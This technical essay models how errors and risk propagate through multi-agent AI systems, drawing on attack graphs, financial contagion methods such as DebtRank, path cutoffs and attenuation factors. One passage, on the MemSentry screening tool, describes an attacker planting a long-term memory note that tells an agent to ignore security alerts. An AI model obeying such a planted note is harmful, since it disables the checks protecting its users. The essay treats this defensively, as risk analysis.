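For the two agents, stopping after one update gives exactly the once-per-task answer of 0.0189. Similarly, in a one-way ring of n agents, where each reads only the agent before it, we can stop after n − 1 updates. Each agent's figure then includes its own mistakes and those of every other agent exactly once. The next update would count the agent's own mistakes a second time.

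With an own risk of 0.01 and weights of 0.9, the fixed point is 0.0917 for a ring of any size, but the correct figure depends on the number of agents:

| Agents in the ring | Updates needed | Correct once-per-task figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.0189 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.0402 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.0628 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.0826 |

The error in the fixed point shrinks by a factor of 0.891 with each agent added to the cycle, because a mistake has to pass through one more agent before it returns to its source. *Recurrent Dynamic Message Passing with Loops for Epidemics on Networks* (2023) describes the same pattern in epidemics, where a loop of length L starts to amplify an infection after L steps and the effect falls exponentially with L.

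In most other graphs, no single number of updates gives the correct probability for every component. For the coding assistant, again with a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, the correct once-per-task failure probabilities are 0.259 for the coder and 0.187 for the reviewer. One update gives the coder's figure exactly but only 0.164 for the reviewer, because the planner's mistakes take two steps to reach the reviewer. A second update raises the reviewer's figure to 0.198, because some of the reviewer's own mistakes have come back through the coder. Further updates only raise the figures, so no number of updates gives 0.187.

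Adding the revision loop doesn't change the reviewer's correct risk figure, because any mistake that reaches the reviewer through the loop has already reached the reviewer once. The new edge raises only the coder's risk.

### Removing a component's influence on itself

Security researchers face this problem in attack graphs, which map the steps an attacker can take through a computer network. Wang, Islam and colleagues (2008), in *An Attack Graph-Based Probabilistic Security Metric*, define the score of a step as the share of attackers who reach it. An attacker who goes around a cycle and returns to a step should be counted only once. To score a step, they remove all edges leading out of it, delete anything that attackers can no longer reach, and calculate the score in the remaining graph. They show that every step gets exactly one score, which represents the probability that an attacker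 reaches it for the first time.

To score agent A this way, we remove the edge from A to B. B keeps its own risk of 0.01, so A's failure probability is 0.0189. To score B, we restore that edge and remove the one from B to A.

Repeating the calculation for each component avoids having to choose one edge to delete permanently. Wang and colleagues distinguish cycles by how attackers can enter them. If attackers cannot enter a cycle, every step in it gets a score of zero. If the cycle has only one entry point, deleting the edge that leads back to that point is safe. With two or more entry points, no single deletion gives the right score for every step. The two agents form a cycle with two entry points, because a mistake can start with either one. Deleting the edge from A to B gives the right figure for A but leaves B at 0.01.

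*Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Matthews, Mace and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical example in which an attacker can reach a company's workstations through a malicious website, or break into the company's web server and use a website there to attack the workstations. The edge from the web server back to the workstations closes a cycle. Deleting that edge would break the cycle, but it would also remove a route by which some attackers first reach the workstations.

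Summaries of the method can mislead about what it removes. *FASHION* (Callahan, Curry and colleagues, 2020) describes it as removing a step's *successors*. Taken literally, this would delete B together with B's own mistakes, leaving A at only 0.01. The paper presents a tool that configures networks to balance security against use. Callahan and colleagues used the method to judge the security of finished configurations, but it was far too slow for comparing the many possible configurations the tool considers.

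Lokhov and Saad describe a faster method. For each edge, it calculates the probability that the sender would be wrong without the recipient's influence, and it passes on only that probability. A therefore receives 0.01 from B rather than 0.0189. The method is exact if the connections form a tree when we ignore the direction of the arrows, as they do in both the two-agent and coding assistant examples. In other graphs, it gives an upper limit on the expected number of affected components.

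A third agent shows how much this restriction matters. Suppose that all three agents read both of the others, with the same own risk and weights as before:

| Method | Two agents | Three agents |
|---|---|---|
| Correct once-per-task figure | 0.0189 | 0.0293 |
| Removing the outgoing edges | 0.0189 | 0.0434 |
| Excluding only the recipient | 0.0189 | 0.167 |
| Noisy-OR fixed point | 0.0917 | 0.988 |

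Excluding the recipient stops A's mistake from coming straight back from B, but the mistake can still return through B and C. Removing A's outgoing edges blocks that route too. The result is still too high because the calculation treats B and C as independent, although they read each other and so are often wrong together.

Požar and Krész (2026), in *Fast and Scalable Influence Estimation in the Independent Cascade Model*, calculate that blocking every possible return requires up to n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ separate values for n components. They propose a compromise that tracks more of a fault's recent route than Lokhov and Saad's method does, and it had the lowest median error on every network in their comparison.

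### Sampling which edges transmit

Random sampling can avoid both the echo and the assumption that upstream agents fail independently. For the once-per-task case, each trial has three steps:

1. For each component, draw at random whether it makes a mistake of its own.
2. For each edge, draw once whether it would transmit a mistake.
3. Starting from the components with mistakes, follow the transmitting edges and mark everything they reach as faulty.

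A component's failure probability is the share of trials in which it is faulty. A cycle does not count the same fault twice, because marking a component as faulty a second time changes nothing. For agents that rewrite their answers every round, the analyst instead draws new mistakes and transmissions for each round.

Požar and Krész note that with 10,000 trials, the standard error of any component's estimated probability is at most 0.005. For the two agents it is about 0.0014, which is small enough to tell 0.0189 from 0.0917. Halving the error takes four times as many trials. In one of Lokhov and Saad's tests, on a social network with 1,899 members, 10,000 trials took about 10 seconds, while their method took 0.08 seconds with an average error of 0.003 per member. AI systems usually have far fewer components, so the extra speed is rarely worth the error that short cycles can cause.

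For a small graph, we can check every combination of transmitting and non-transmitting edges instead of sampling. The 15 edges in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulated bank have 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations, which a computer can check almost instantly. But each additional edge doubles the number of combinations, and 60 edges have more than a billion billion.

No efficient exact method is likely to exist for graphs in general. If every edge transmits with a probability of one half, all combinations of transmitting edges are equally likely, so we can calculate how many of them connect two components from the exact probability that a fault gets from one to the other. Leslie Valiant showed in 1979 that this counting problem is #P-complete, which means that an efficient solution would also let us efficiently count the solutions to any problem whose solutions are individually easy to check. The exact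 probability is therefore #P-hard to calculate. Provan (1986) proved in *The Complexity of Reliability Computations in Planar and Acyclic Graphs* that the problem is just as hard in acyclic graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges and have at most three edges at each node, so cycles are not the source of the difficulty.

Ordinary sampling has trouble with rare failures. If a component fails once in a million tasks, 10,000 trials will probably include no failures. *An FPRAS for two terminal reliability in directed acyclic graphs* (Feng and Guo, 2023) gives an efficient method that keeps the relative error small however rare the event is, but only for acyclic graphs. *Approximating two-terminal network reliability* (Feng, Fu and Guo, 2026) extends this to all directed graphs, including those with cycles. The newer algorithm first searches for routes to the components that faults reach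 most easily, then reuses those searches to find routes to the others. Its running time grows roughly with the number of components times the number of edges.

The algorithm calculates the probability of getting from one starting point to one destination. We can include each component's own risk by adding an imaginary starting point with an edge to every component, weighted by that component's risk. The guarantee covers the chance that a fault arrives. Feng and colleagues give evidence that no equally efficient method exists for the chance that it does not, which would matter for a component almost certain to fail.

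### Shared causes

A fault can be counted twice even in a graph without cycles. In *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs*, Homer, Zhang and colleagues (2013) describe an attacker who succeeds at a first step half the time and then has five ways to take the second, each of which also works half the time. The correct chance of completing both steps is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5⁵) = 0.48. Treating the five routes as independent gives 1 − 0.75⁵ = 0.76, because it counts the shared first step as a separate attempt for each route. Homer and colleagues criticize Wang and colleagues' method for assuming independence, because they rarely saw independent attack paths in real networks.

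Two agents built on the same base model have a similar problem. Suppose that half of each agent's 1% own risk comes from flaws in the base model, which affect both agents at once. The base model then fails with a probability of 0.005, and each agent has a separate own risk of about 0.005. We can calculate the two cases separately:

- If the base model fails, A is wrong for certain.
- If it does not, A is wrong with a probability of about 1 − 0.995 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.005) = 0.0095.

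The overall probability is 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0095 = 0.0145, compared with 0.0189 for independent agents.

Adding the base model to the graph as a component and applying noisy-OR still counts its failures twice, because they reach A both directly and through B. The result is 0.0189 again, even after removing A's outgoing edge. Homer and colleagues avoid the double counting by splitting the calculation into cases, as above, although the number of cases can double with each additional shared cause. Sampling doesn't require this split, because each trial draws the base model's failure once and applies it to both agents.

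Shared causes lower the risk in these examples because any one mistake is enough to make an agent wrong, but they raise it when safety depends on at least one agent being right. Suppose A and B work separately and a mistake does damage only if both make it. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 0.01% of tasks. If half of each agent's own risk is shared, both are wrong in about 0.5%, or 50 times as often. A team can measure this by giving both agents the same tasks, without letting them read each other's answers, and counting how often both are wrong.

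## What is lost by ignoring long paths?

An analyst can also estimate risk in a cyclic graph by following only paths up to a fixed length. This always produces a finite estimate, even when the loop gain is above 1. How good the estimate is depends on which paths the limit excludes and whether faults in the real system could travel along them.

### Limits on edges, components and transmissions

A path-length cutoff limits the number of edges. With a cutoff of K, the additive rule keeps only the first K + 1 terms of the sum over paths:

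r = b + Wb + W²b + … + Wᴷb

Ignoring paths longer than K edges gives the same figures as K rounds of simultaneous updating, starting from the components' own risks. In the coding assistant with a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, a cutoff of 2 gives the coder a risk of 33.50 dollars, compared with 39.29 without a limit. The missing 5.79 dollars come from paths with three or more edges, such as the one from planner to coder to reviewer and back to the coder.

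Another limit is to exclude paths that visit the same component twice. This suits faults that do no new damage when they return to a component. It can require a lot of computation, because an analyst must track which components each path has visited. If ten agents all read one another, almost a million such paths end at each agent, while one round of ordinary updating takes 90 multiplications.

The analyst can also let each component pass on risk only once, but the result then depends on how the calculation starts. If the analyst introduces every component's own risk at the same time, the planner, coder and reviewer all transmit in the first round and cannot transmit again. The planner's risk then never passes through the coder to the reviewer, although that path contains no cycle. It does reach the reviewer if the analyst does a separate run for each component's own risk and adds up the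 results.

| Limit | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| At most two edges | 33.50 | 21.50 |
| No component visited twice | 27.50 | 20.00 |
| Each component transmits once, all faults start together | 27.50 | 17.00 |
| Each component transmits once, separate runs | 35.00 | 21.50 |
| No limit | 39.29 | 28.57 |

### Letting each bank transmit once

The best-known method that limits transmissions is *DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012), which measures how much of the value in a financial network is affected when one institution gets into trouble. The weight from a borrower to a lender is the lender's exposure to the borrower divided by the lender's capital, with a maximum of 1. When a loss first reaches an institution, it becomes distressed, passes on a share of the loss in the next step, and then becomes inactive. An inactive institution can still suffer losses but no longer passes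 them on, so the process must end.

Battiston and colleagues allow a loss to return to its source once, which they consider realistic. They object to further trips because these would count one institution's impact on another repeatedly, and the total impact could exceed 1. They also reject deleting the cycles, because that would remove many links and strongly underestimate the impact. They say they want to exclude paths that use the same edge twice. In the coding assistant, the separate runs in the table keep exactly the paths that use no edge twice.

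They applied the method to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the US Federal Reserve's emergency programs between 2008 and 2010. These form a strongly connected group, and 99.1% of the pairs are one or two edges apart. On average, the default of a single institution would have affected 8% of the network's value at the start of the crisis and 52% at the peak. The loans between the institutions were confidential, so the researchers used shareholdings as a stand-in and advise caution about the results.

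In a second experiment, all 22 institutions started with a loss of 10%, and total losses ranged from 22% to 65%, depending on the period. Since every institution was distressed from the start, each transmitted losses in the first step and then became inactive. These figures therefore include only losses that crossed a single edge.

Bardoscia, Battiston and colleagues (2015), in a paper also titled *DebtRank*, let losses keep circulating. Starting from the banks' balance sheets, they assume that when a borrower loses part of its capital, its lenders write down their loans to it by the same proportion. If the borrower later loses more, the lenders write the loans down again. Each step passes on only the new loss, so a loss that returns to a bank adds a further write-down without counting the first one again.

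This detail is easy to get wrong in a program. Suppose the coding assistant's components pass on their whole accumulated risk in every round and add what they receive to what they already have. The coder's figure reaches 41 dollars after two rounds, above the correct total of 39.29, and then grows without limit. Bardoscia and colleagues warn that simply removing the one-transmission limit from the original method would double-count losses in this way.

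The original method provably never gives higher losses than the revised one. After a shock to one bank, the two methods give the same loss for every bank connected to it by a single path. With several paths, the original can give a lower loss even if the graph has no cycles. Suppose that the coding assistant has no revision loop, the reviewer reads the plan directly with a weight of 0.1, and a release agent uses the reviewer's output with a weight of 1. Of the planner's 10 dollars of risk, 1 dollar reaches the reviewer directly, and the reviewer passes it on. Another 3 dollars arrive through the coding assistant one step later, but the original method has already made the reviewer inactive, so it doesn't pass them on. The release agent therefore inherits 1 dollar from the planner instead of 4.

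Bardoscia and colleagues also tested their method on 183 European banks, using balance sheets from 2008 to 2013. They knew only each bank's total lending and borrowing, so they generated 100 plausible networks of loans. When every bank's assets outside the network lost a small part of their value, total losses were 1.3 times as large in 2008 as an earlier study had found with the original method, and 1.7 times as large in 2013. Because the shock hit all banks at once, the original method would have stopped after one step, so the ratios roughly show how much a cutoff of one edge leaves out. The ratio may be lower in 2008 only because losses that year were close to their maximum and many banks had little left to lose.

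*What is the Minimal Systemic Risk in Financial Exposure Networks?* (2019) acknowledges that the original method can underestimate risk but still uses it, partly because other researchers use it more widely than the alternatives.

For AI systems, the revised method fits mistakes that cause new damage on every pass around the loop. A limit of one transmission fits a workflow in which each agent produces output only once, and such a workflow has no cycle.

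### How much a cutoff can omit

Under the additive rule, we can limit the omitted risk without calculating it. Let B be the largest own risk of any component, and q the largest row sum (the total weight on the edges into a component). Risk that has crossed one edge adds at most qB to a component, because each upstream risk is at most B and the weights add up to at most q. Risk that has crossed two edges adds at most q²B, and so on. If q is below 1, everything beyond a cutoff of K adds up to at most:

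omitted risk ≤ B × (qᴷ⁺¹ + qᴷ⁺² + …) = B × qᴷ⁺¹ / (1 − q)

By the same reasoning, the total risk without a cutoff is at most B / (1 − q). The cutoff therefore omits at most a fraction qᴷ⁺¹ of the bound on the total. The table gives the smallest cutoff that keeps this fraction below 5% or 1%:

| Largest row sum | K for 5% | K for 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 20 |
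| 0.9 | 28 | 43 |
| 0.99 | 298 | 458 |

Weak edges do not guarantee a low q. Suppose ten agents each read the other nine, every edge has a weight of 0.1, and all agents have the same own risk. A path of three edges carries only a thousandth of the original risk, but 729 such paths end at each agent. Here q is 0.9, and a cutoff of 3 captures only 34% of the total. *Transient Signal Propagation in Heterogeneous Networks under Various Inputs* (2025) describes the same effect for signals in dense networks, where the number of routes grows with their length and can outweigh the weakening along each one.

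The 5% applies to the bound on the total, so an individual component can lose a much larger share. If a component has no risk of its own and its only source of risk is four edges away, a cutoff of 3 removes all of its risk, though the limit in dollars still holds. *Analytic-Walk Rotary Positional Encodings for Graphs* (2026), which is about feeding graphs to neural networks, derives a limit of the same form and describes it as a worst case, because contributions from different paths can cancel in that setting. Risks under the additive rule don't cancel, but the limit is still loose when most components' row sums or own risks are below the maximum.

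For the coding assistant, we again have to use the largest column sum, 0.6, instead of the row sum. The components' own risks total 35 dollars, so a cutoff of 2 omits at most 35 × 0.6³ / 0.4 = 18.90 dollars across all components, and the actual amount omitted is 12.86 dollars.

### Why the error always has the same sign

Every omitted term is a product of own risks and weights, so if none of these is negative, a cutoff always understates the full sum. With a reviewer-to-coder weight of 1.8, the full sum is infinite, but a cutoff of 4 gives only 94 dollars for the coder. An analyst who uses a cutoff therefore needs to check the spectral radius separately.

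Negative weights would remove this guarantee. When a higher estimate prompts more checking, as in the earlier example, successive estimates alternate above and below the fixed point, so ignoring long paths can make the result too high or too low.

A cutoff can also change which component looks most dangerous. Suppose the coding assistant includes a separate deployment script with a risk of 36 dollars and no dependencies. The script ranks above the coder when the cutoff is 2 or 3, but the coder ranks first when the cutoff is 4 or more.

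Economists have long used such cutoffs. *Power Series Inversion of the Leontief Matrix* (Saibel and Berger, 1957) credits F. V. Waugh with using the first terms of the series in calculations about industries that buy from one another, to avoid the rounding errors of direct solution. A direct solver now handles the additive rule easily for most AI systems, so saving computation is no longer much of a reason to use a cutoff.

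Environmental analysts add up the energy used by a product's makers, their suppliers, the suppliers' suppliers, and so on, and they have measured how much they miss by stopping early. Lenzen's *Uncertainty in IO-based LCI* compared such partial counts with the full sum for Australian industries. Going back two stages meant examining about 10,000 supply chains and usually captured only 50% to 80% of the energy, though one stage was enough for electricity generation. Because the missed share varies by industry, a comparison between a plastic bottle and a glass one can be unfair even if the analyst stops at the same stage for both.

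These percentages do not carry over to AI systems, which have far fewer components than an economy has suppliers, but both sources of error that Lenzen compares still matter. Most individual coefficients in the full calculation were uncertain by 20% to 80%, but the totals were uncertain by only about 10% to 20%, because independent errors partly cancel. Errors from a cutoff are all in the same direction, so they do not cancel. Errors in the transmission weights between AI agents may cancel less than those in Lenzen's coefficients, because a team that estimates every weight with the same test could overestimate or underestimate them all.

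Cutoff error is also hard to estimate from outside. *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input‐Output Analysis* (Ward, Wenz and colleagues, 2018) found that the estimates depend heavily on modeling choices and that stricter cutoff criteria reduced the error only slightly.

### When the real loop stops too

If the software stops the loop after a fixed number of rounds, however, the cutoff is the correct answer and the full sum is an approximation. Faults cannot travel along the longer paths, so the full sum includes harm that never occurs. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) describes a fixed number of rounds as the usual design for debates between agents, with two rounds in an influential early study and three to five in later work.

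In a debate where all agents write at the same time, ignoring paths longer than K edges is equivalent to unrolling the loop for K exchanges. Each answer depends on the other agents' answers from the previous round, so after K exchanges the longest path to a final answer has K edges, and the unrolled graph contains exactly the paths that the cutoff keeps. K noisy-OR updates also cover exactly these paths, as long as each new answer can contain a new mistake. If the agents write their first answers independently, a three-round debate has only two exchanges, so K = 2.

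When agents take turns, a limit on rounds does not correspond to any single limit on edges. Suppose the coding assistant always stops after its second review. Unrolling gives 25 dollars for the first draft, 20 after the first review, 35 for the second draft and 26 for the code the user receives. A cutoff of three edges gives the reviewer 25.10 dollars, because it omits the four-edge path that starts with the plan. A cutoff of four edges gives 26.45 dollars, because it adds a path on which the reviewer's comments go around the loop twice, which would require a third review.

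The number of rounds often varies. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that 24.3% of the debates it examined ended after one round and 36.7% ran for five or more. The analyst can calculate a figure for each length and average them, weighting each by how often that length occurs. If half of the coding assistant's batches stop after the first review and half after the second, the average is 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 26 = 23 dollars.

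This average assumes that batches of different lengths start out equally risky, which is doubtful. The same study's figures imply that about 90% of the one-round debates reached a correct answer, compared with about 45% of the longer ones. Extra rounds may have introduced errors, but agents probably also argue longer about hard questions. Analysts therefore have to measure own risks separately for short and long runs.

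An emergency step limit in the software is a poor guide to the cutoff K. LangGraph, a library for building agents as graphs, ends a run with an error if it reaches the maximum number of steps before a stop condition, according to LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT*. Setting K to this maximum would match the length of the runs that failed this way, while most successful runs may be much shorter.

### Three updates for three rounds

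Lin and colleagues directly tested how the number of updates affects predictions about AI agents. Before any agent writes anything, their system, HalluProp, estimates which ones will give a false answer. A text encoder turns each agent's role description and the question into lists of numbers. A trained model separates the parts of the role that fit the question from the rest, and a poor fit raises the agent's own risk. The transmission weight of an edge depends on how well the sender's role fits the question, how susceptible the receiver's role makes it, and how many connections each has. HalluProp starts from each agent's own risk and applies the noisy-OR update K times.

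The agents ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o, Llama-3-8B or Qwen-2-7B, all of which are now old. They answered 500 questions from each of three datasets: MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics) and MedQA (medical exams). The connections between agents were random, with 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the possible edges on average, and some agents had vague or misleading roles. The agents interacted for three rounds. An agent counted as hallucinating if its answer did not match the reference answer.

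The measure of success was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen agent with a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen agent with a correct one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Number of updates | Average AUROC (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 78.5 |
| 2 | 82.9 |
| 3 | 84.6 |
| 4 or 5 | within 0.3 of the figure for 3 |

On GPT-3.5-turbo, switching off propagation lowered the score from 84.8% to 66.9%. AUROC varied more with the benchmark than with the number of agents. With three to seven agents, it stayed between 85% and 90% on MMLU and MATH, and between 75% and 80% on MedQA.

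The scores also helped choose which agent to change. Cutting the riskiest agent's outgoing edges raised average accuracy from 55.7% in ordinary debate to 63.6%, and giving that agent a more cautious role raised it to 67.6%. But the comparison does not include giving the cautious role to an agent picked at random. Some agents had deliberately bad roles, so part of the gain may come from replacing one of those roles.

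The rise from one update to three is evidence that direct neighbors do not account for all the differences between agents. Lin and colleagues attribute the plateau to transmission weights below 1, which weaken risk along each path. That can't be the whole explanation, because such weights do not guarantee fast convergence. For the two agents in the previous section, with own risks of 0.01 and weights of 0.9, three updates give a risk of 0.034, which is 37% of the fixed point.

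A simpler explanation is that the experiment lasted only three rounds. A false claim can cross at most three edges in that time, so a fourth update adds only paths that no claim could have taken. If the gains of 4.4 and 1.7 points had kept shrinking at the same rate, the fourth update would have added about 0.7 points. The observed change was smaller, which fits this explanation, although two gains are too few to establish a trend.

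The networks were also small. In a fully connected group, every agent is one edge away from every other, so later updates mostly send the same risk around again. This can raise all the scores without changing their order, and AUROC depends only on the order. AUROC can therefore plateau while the estimated failure probabilities are still rising or are far too high.

The comparison also depends on how the researchers trained the model. If they retrained it for each number of updates, it could learn larger weights to make up for missing paths. If they trained it once for three updates, its weights would be too small for a single update, which would put the shorter calculation at a disadvantage.

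Running the same agents for one, three and six rounds would help separate these explanations. If the best number of updates rose with the number of rounds, the cutoff would reflect the real process. The agents might also stop changing their answers early. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for debates, found that accuracy tends to level off or fluctuate as rounds are added. But average accuracy can stay steady while some agents correct their mistakes and others abandon correct answers.

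### A depth limit on a graph without cycles

*MemSentry* (Roy and Basu, 2026) uses a cutoff of 3 for a different purpose. It screens notes before an AI agent saves them to long-term memory, because an attacker could plant a note telling the agent to ignore security alerts. For each note, it starts from the components the note affects directly and finds everything downstream within three edges. The note's "attack radius" is the share of all components found this way.

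Roy and Basu explain that the depth limit makes the search end in graphs with cycles. A search that never visits the same component twice would end without the limit. Their test graph also has no cycles, because its 20 components are placed in a random order and all 28 edges point forward in that order. The limit's only possible effect on this graph is therefore to leave out components that are four or more edges away.

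The remainder bound does not support this limit. MemSentry counts in full every component it reaches, as if each edge had a transmission weight of 1, so a component four edges away matters as much as an adjacent one.

The attack radius makes up only a tenth of MemSentry's risk score, so missing four of the 20 components lowers its contribution by just 0.02. The effect on access checks can be larger. Suppose a note affects a chain of five components, the last is twice as critical as each of the others, and the note's author has access to all but the last. MemSentry weights access by how critical each component is, so the access risk should be 2/6 = 0.33, above the limit of 0.30 for automatic acceptance. With a depth limit of 3, the search stops at the fourth component, so the computed access risk is zero.

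Long-term memory also weakens the case for matching a cutoff to the number of rounds. As Roy and Basu point out, a single planted note can keep influencing an agent's reasoning and actions without further action by the attacker. The coding assistant may stop after two reviews, with harm of 26 dollars per batch, but a path through its saved notes continues into the next batch. If half of each batch's harm recurs in the next, the long-run harm is 26 + 13 + 6.50 + … = 52 dollars per batch, twice what the cutoff gives.

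## What does an attenuation factor change?

A path-length cutoff counts risk in full up to a certain distance and ignores the rest. An attenuation factor reduces it gradually instead. The analyst picks a number d below 1 and multiplies every transmission weight by it, which replaces W with dW in the additive rule:

r = b + dWb + d²W²b + d³W³b + … = (I − dW)⁻¹ b

An attenuation factor d multiplies the contribution of a k-edge path by dᵏ. With d = 0.85, a path's contribution falls to 85% of its unattenuated value after one edge, 44% after five and 20% after ten.

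Multiplying all the weights by d also multiplies the spectral radius by d, so the sum is finite whenever d is below 1 divided by the spectral radius of W. A small enough d therefore always exists, but choosing d below 1 does not guarantee a finite sum. If three agents each read the other two with a weight of 0.6, the spectral radius is 1.2, so d has to be below 0.83. The value 0.85, commonly used in the web-ranking method PageRank, would still give an infinite sum.

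### Katz's measure of status

The idea goes back to *A New Status Index Derived from Sociometric Analysis* (Katz, 1953), which measures a person's standing in a group by who chooses them as well as by how many people do. Members choose each other by answering a question such as who in the group really knows what is going on. The index adds up the direct choices a person receives, the choices their choosers receive, and so on. Katz assumes that each link independently has the same probability a of being effective, so a chain of k links gets a weight of aᵏ.

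In Katz's example, with six people and a = 0.5, person A receives only two votes, but they come from the two most popular members. A scores highest, at 0.47, just ahead of F, who has four votes and scores 0.45. B and C, who vote for each other and get no other votes, fall from 0.20 on the usual index to 0.04.

Katz concedes that links are not equal and independent, but calls the assumption a reasonable first approximation. The method works only if 1/a is larger than the largest eigenvalue of the choice matrix. For general use, Katz suggests setting 1/a between one and about two times that eigenvalue.

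In Katz's data, a link either exists or doesn't, so the attenuation factor *a* is the only transmission weight in the model. A risk model already has a weight for each edge, so an attenuation factor reduces transmission a second time and needs its own justification.

### Two methods called damping

Programs and papers use "damping" both for attenuation, which moves the fixed point, and for relaxation, which averages old and new estimates without moving it. Suppose the coding assistant, with a reviewer-to-coder weight of 0.5, has reached its fixed point of 39.29 dollars for the coder and 28.57 for the reviewer. With attenuation at d = 0.85, the next update lowers the coder's figure to 20 + 0.425 × 10 + 0.425 × 28.57 = 36.39 dollars. Further updates lower both figures to a new fixed point of 33.67 dollars for the coder and 22.17 for the reviewer.

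An analyst who doesn't know whether a program's setting is an attenuation factor can run the program to convergence with two different values of that setting. If the update rule has only one fixed point for each value and the results differ, the setting is an attenuation factor.

Attenuation also changes risk figures that can be calculated exactly without it. Without the revision loop, the ordinary calculation from upstream to downstream gave the reviewer a risk of 20 dollars. A factor of 0.85 on every edge lowers it to 17.37 dollars. An analyst who wants to weaken just the cycle could apply the factor only to the edges inside the strongly connected group.

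Attenuation also does not correct for counting the same fault twice. In the earlier example of two agents that read each other's answers, each agent had an own risk of 0.01, and the correct once-per-task failure probability was 0.0189 with weights of 0.9. Noisy-OR gives this figure if d is 0.53. With weights of 0.5, the right factor would be 0.67. The analyst would have to know the correct answer already to choose the factor. A factor that offsets the double counting also weakens the direct path from one agent to the other, which the original calculation had right.

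### Hiding an amplifying loop

The table shows the coder's risk for two versions of the coding assistant. In the first, the reviewer-to-coder weight is 0.5 and the loop gain is 0.3. In the second, the weight is 1.8 and the loop gain is 1.08.

| Attenuation factor | Coder, loop gain 0.3 | Coder, loop gain 1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25.68 | 37 |
| 0.8 | 32.18 | 101 |
| 0.85 | 33.67 | 145 |
| 0.9 | 35.34 | 260 |
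| 0.95 | 37.20 | 1,316 |
| 1 (no attenuation) | 39.29 | no finite answer |

When the loop is weak, raising the factor from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the coder's figure by only 10%. In the amplifying version, the same change increases it by 158%. Halving the coder's own risk, which might take months of work, would lower the figure from $260 to $181. Changing the factor from 0.9 to 0.85 would lower the same $260 to $145.

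The attenuation turns a loop gain of 1.08 into 1.08 × 0.85² = 0.78, so repeated updating converges even though the original loop amplifies harm. The resulting figure of 145 dollars is positive and looks like a plausible cost, so it doesn't reveal the problem. Longer cycles can hide more amplification because the factor applies once per edge. With d = 0.85, a cycle of ten edges could multiply harm by five on every trip before attenuation and still produce a finite answer.

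Analysts should therefore check the spectral radius of the original weights before they apply a factor. If the radius is 1 or more, the additive rule needs a real limit, such as the number of rounds or the most the company can lose.

### From local to global influence

Like a cutoff, the factor can change which component ranks as most dangerous. A factor of 0.85 lowers the coder's risk to 33.67 dollars, below the 36 dollars of the deployment script from the previous section.

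Benzi and Klymko (2013), in *On the limiting behavior of parameter-dependent network centrality measures*, describe such a factor as a way to shift a ranking from local to global influence. They prove that in strongly connected networks, when the factor is very small, only single edges matter and the ranking follows the number of edges at each node, or their total weight. They also prove that in these networks, as the factor approaches its upper limit, very long paths dominate and the ranking approaches the one given by the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue.

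The result for small factors assumes that all nodes start with the same value. Components usually differ in their own risk, and with a small enough factor the ranking matches the order of those risks. The result for large factors holds for any positive starting values, so as the factor nears its limit, the components' own risks stop affecting the ranking.

In the amplifying version, for example, suppose the coder's own risk is 5 dollars and the reviewer's is 20. With d = 0.2, the reviewer ranks first, with 21.66 dollars against 13.80 for the coder. With d = 0.96, just below the limit of 0.962, the coder ranks first, with about 9,500 dollars against 5,500. The coder's figure is then 1.73 times the reviewer's, the same ratio as with the original own risks of 20 and 5 dollars. If a team improved the reviewer, both figures would fall, but the ranking would stay the same.

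Benzi and Klymko point out that scores become extremely sensitive near the limit, even though rankings hardly change there. For rankings, they recommend factors between 0.5 and 0.9 times the limit, which is close to Katz's range. In the amplifying version with the original own risks, this range is 0.48 to 0.87, and the coder's risk varies from 36 to 169 dollars within it.

### Runs that may end at any point

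Attenuation gives the exact average harm if a run has the same chance of ending before each handoff. If the software continues to another handoff with probability 0.85, a run completes a path of k edges with probability 0.85ᵏ and makes 5.7 handoffs on average. The amplifying loop's expected harm would then be 145 dollars. Most runs would end early, and a few long ones would cause much of the damage.

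Real runs may come close to this pattern. Of the agent debates mentioned in the previous section, 24.3% ended after one round. If the same share of the remaining debates had ended after each later round, 33% would have lasted five rounds or more. The actual figure was 36.7%. But long debates may start with harder questions, and a single set of own risks would not account for that difference.

### Discounting and doubt

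Economists discount future losses, which also multiplies the loss by a constant at each step. For AI agents the effect is tiny, because a handoff takes seconds or minutes. Even in a loop that includes monthly retraining, a discount rate of 5% a year gives a factor of 0.996 per month. At that rate, a factor of 0.85 would require each edge to take more than three years.

An analyst may also be unsure whether distant links exist. Suppose the analyst is 85% sure that the reviewer's comments influence the coder, and that the weight is 0.5 if the link exists. The coder's risk is then 39.29 dollars with probability 0.85 and 25 dollars otherwise, which averages 37.15 dollars. Multiplying the weight by 0.85 instead gives 36.41 dollars. This is slightly too low because the calculation applies the 0.85 again each time a path uses the edge, even though the edge either exists for every use or for none.

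The error is much larger if the weight could be 1.8. The additive rule then has an 85% chance of giving no finite answer, so the average is infinite. Multiplying the weight by 0.85, however, gives a loop gain of 0.918 and a risk of $398. Calculating the two cases separately and reporting both would be better.

### The chance that someone catches the error

The most natural justification for an attenuation factor is that agents catch some of the errors they receive. A team can measure how often they do, but a single factor rarely fits the measurements.

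Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, changed 346 numbers in the output of a research agent. Three more agents then used that output in turn to calculate ratios, write a financial report and review it. Without any added checks, the share of wrong numbers that the evaluation could still find in the text fell as follows:

| After | Wrong numbers still present | Share of the previous stage |
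|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 96.8% | |
| Analyst | 92.2% | 0.95 |
| Writer | 65.9% | 0.71 |
| Reviewer | 60.7% | 0.92 |

A factor of 0.86 at every handoff would give the right total for the whole chain, but it would be too low for two of the handoffs and too high for the third. The shares may also exaggerate how much risk disappears, because a writer can leave out a wrong number and keep a conclusion based on it.

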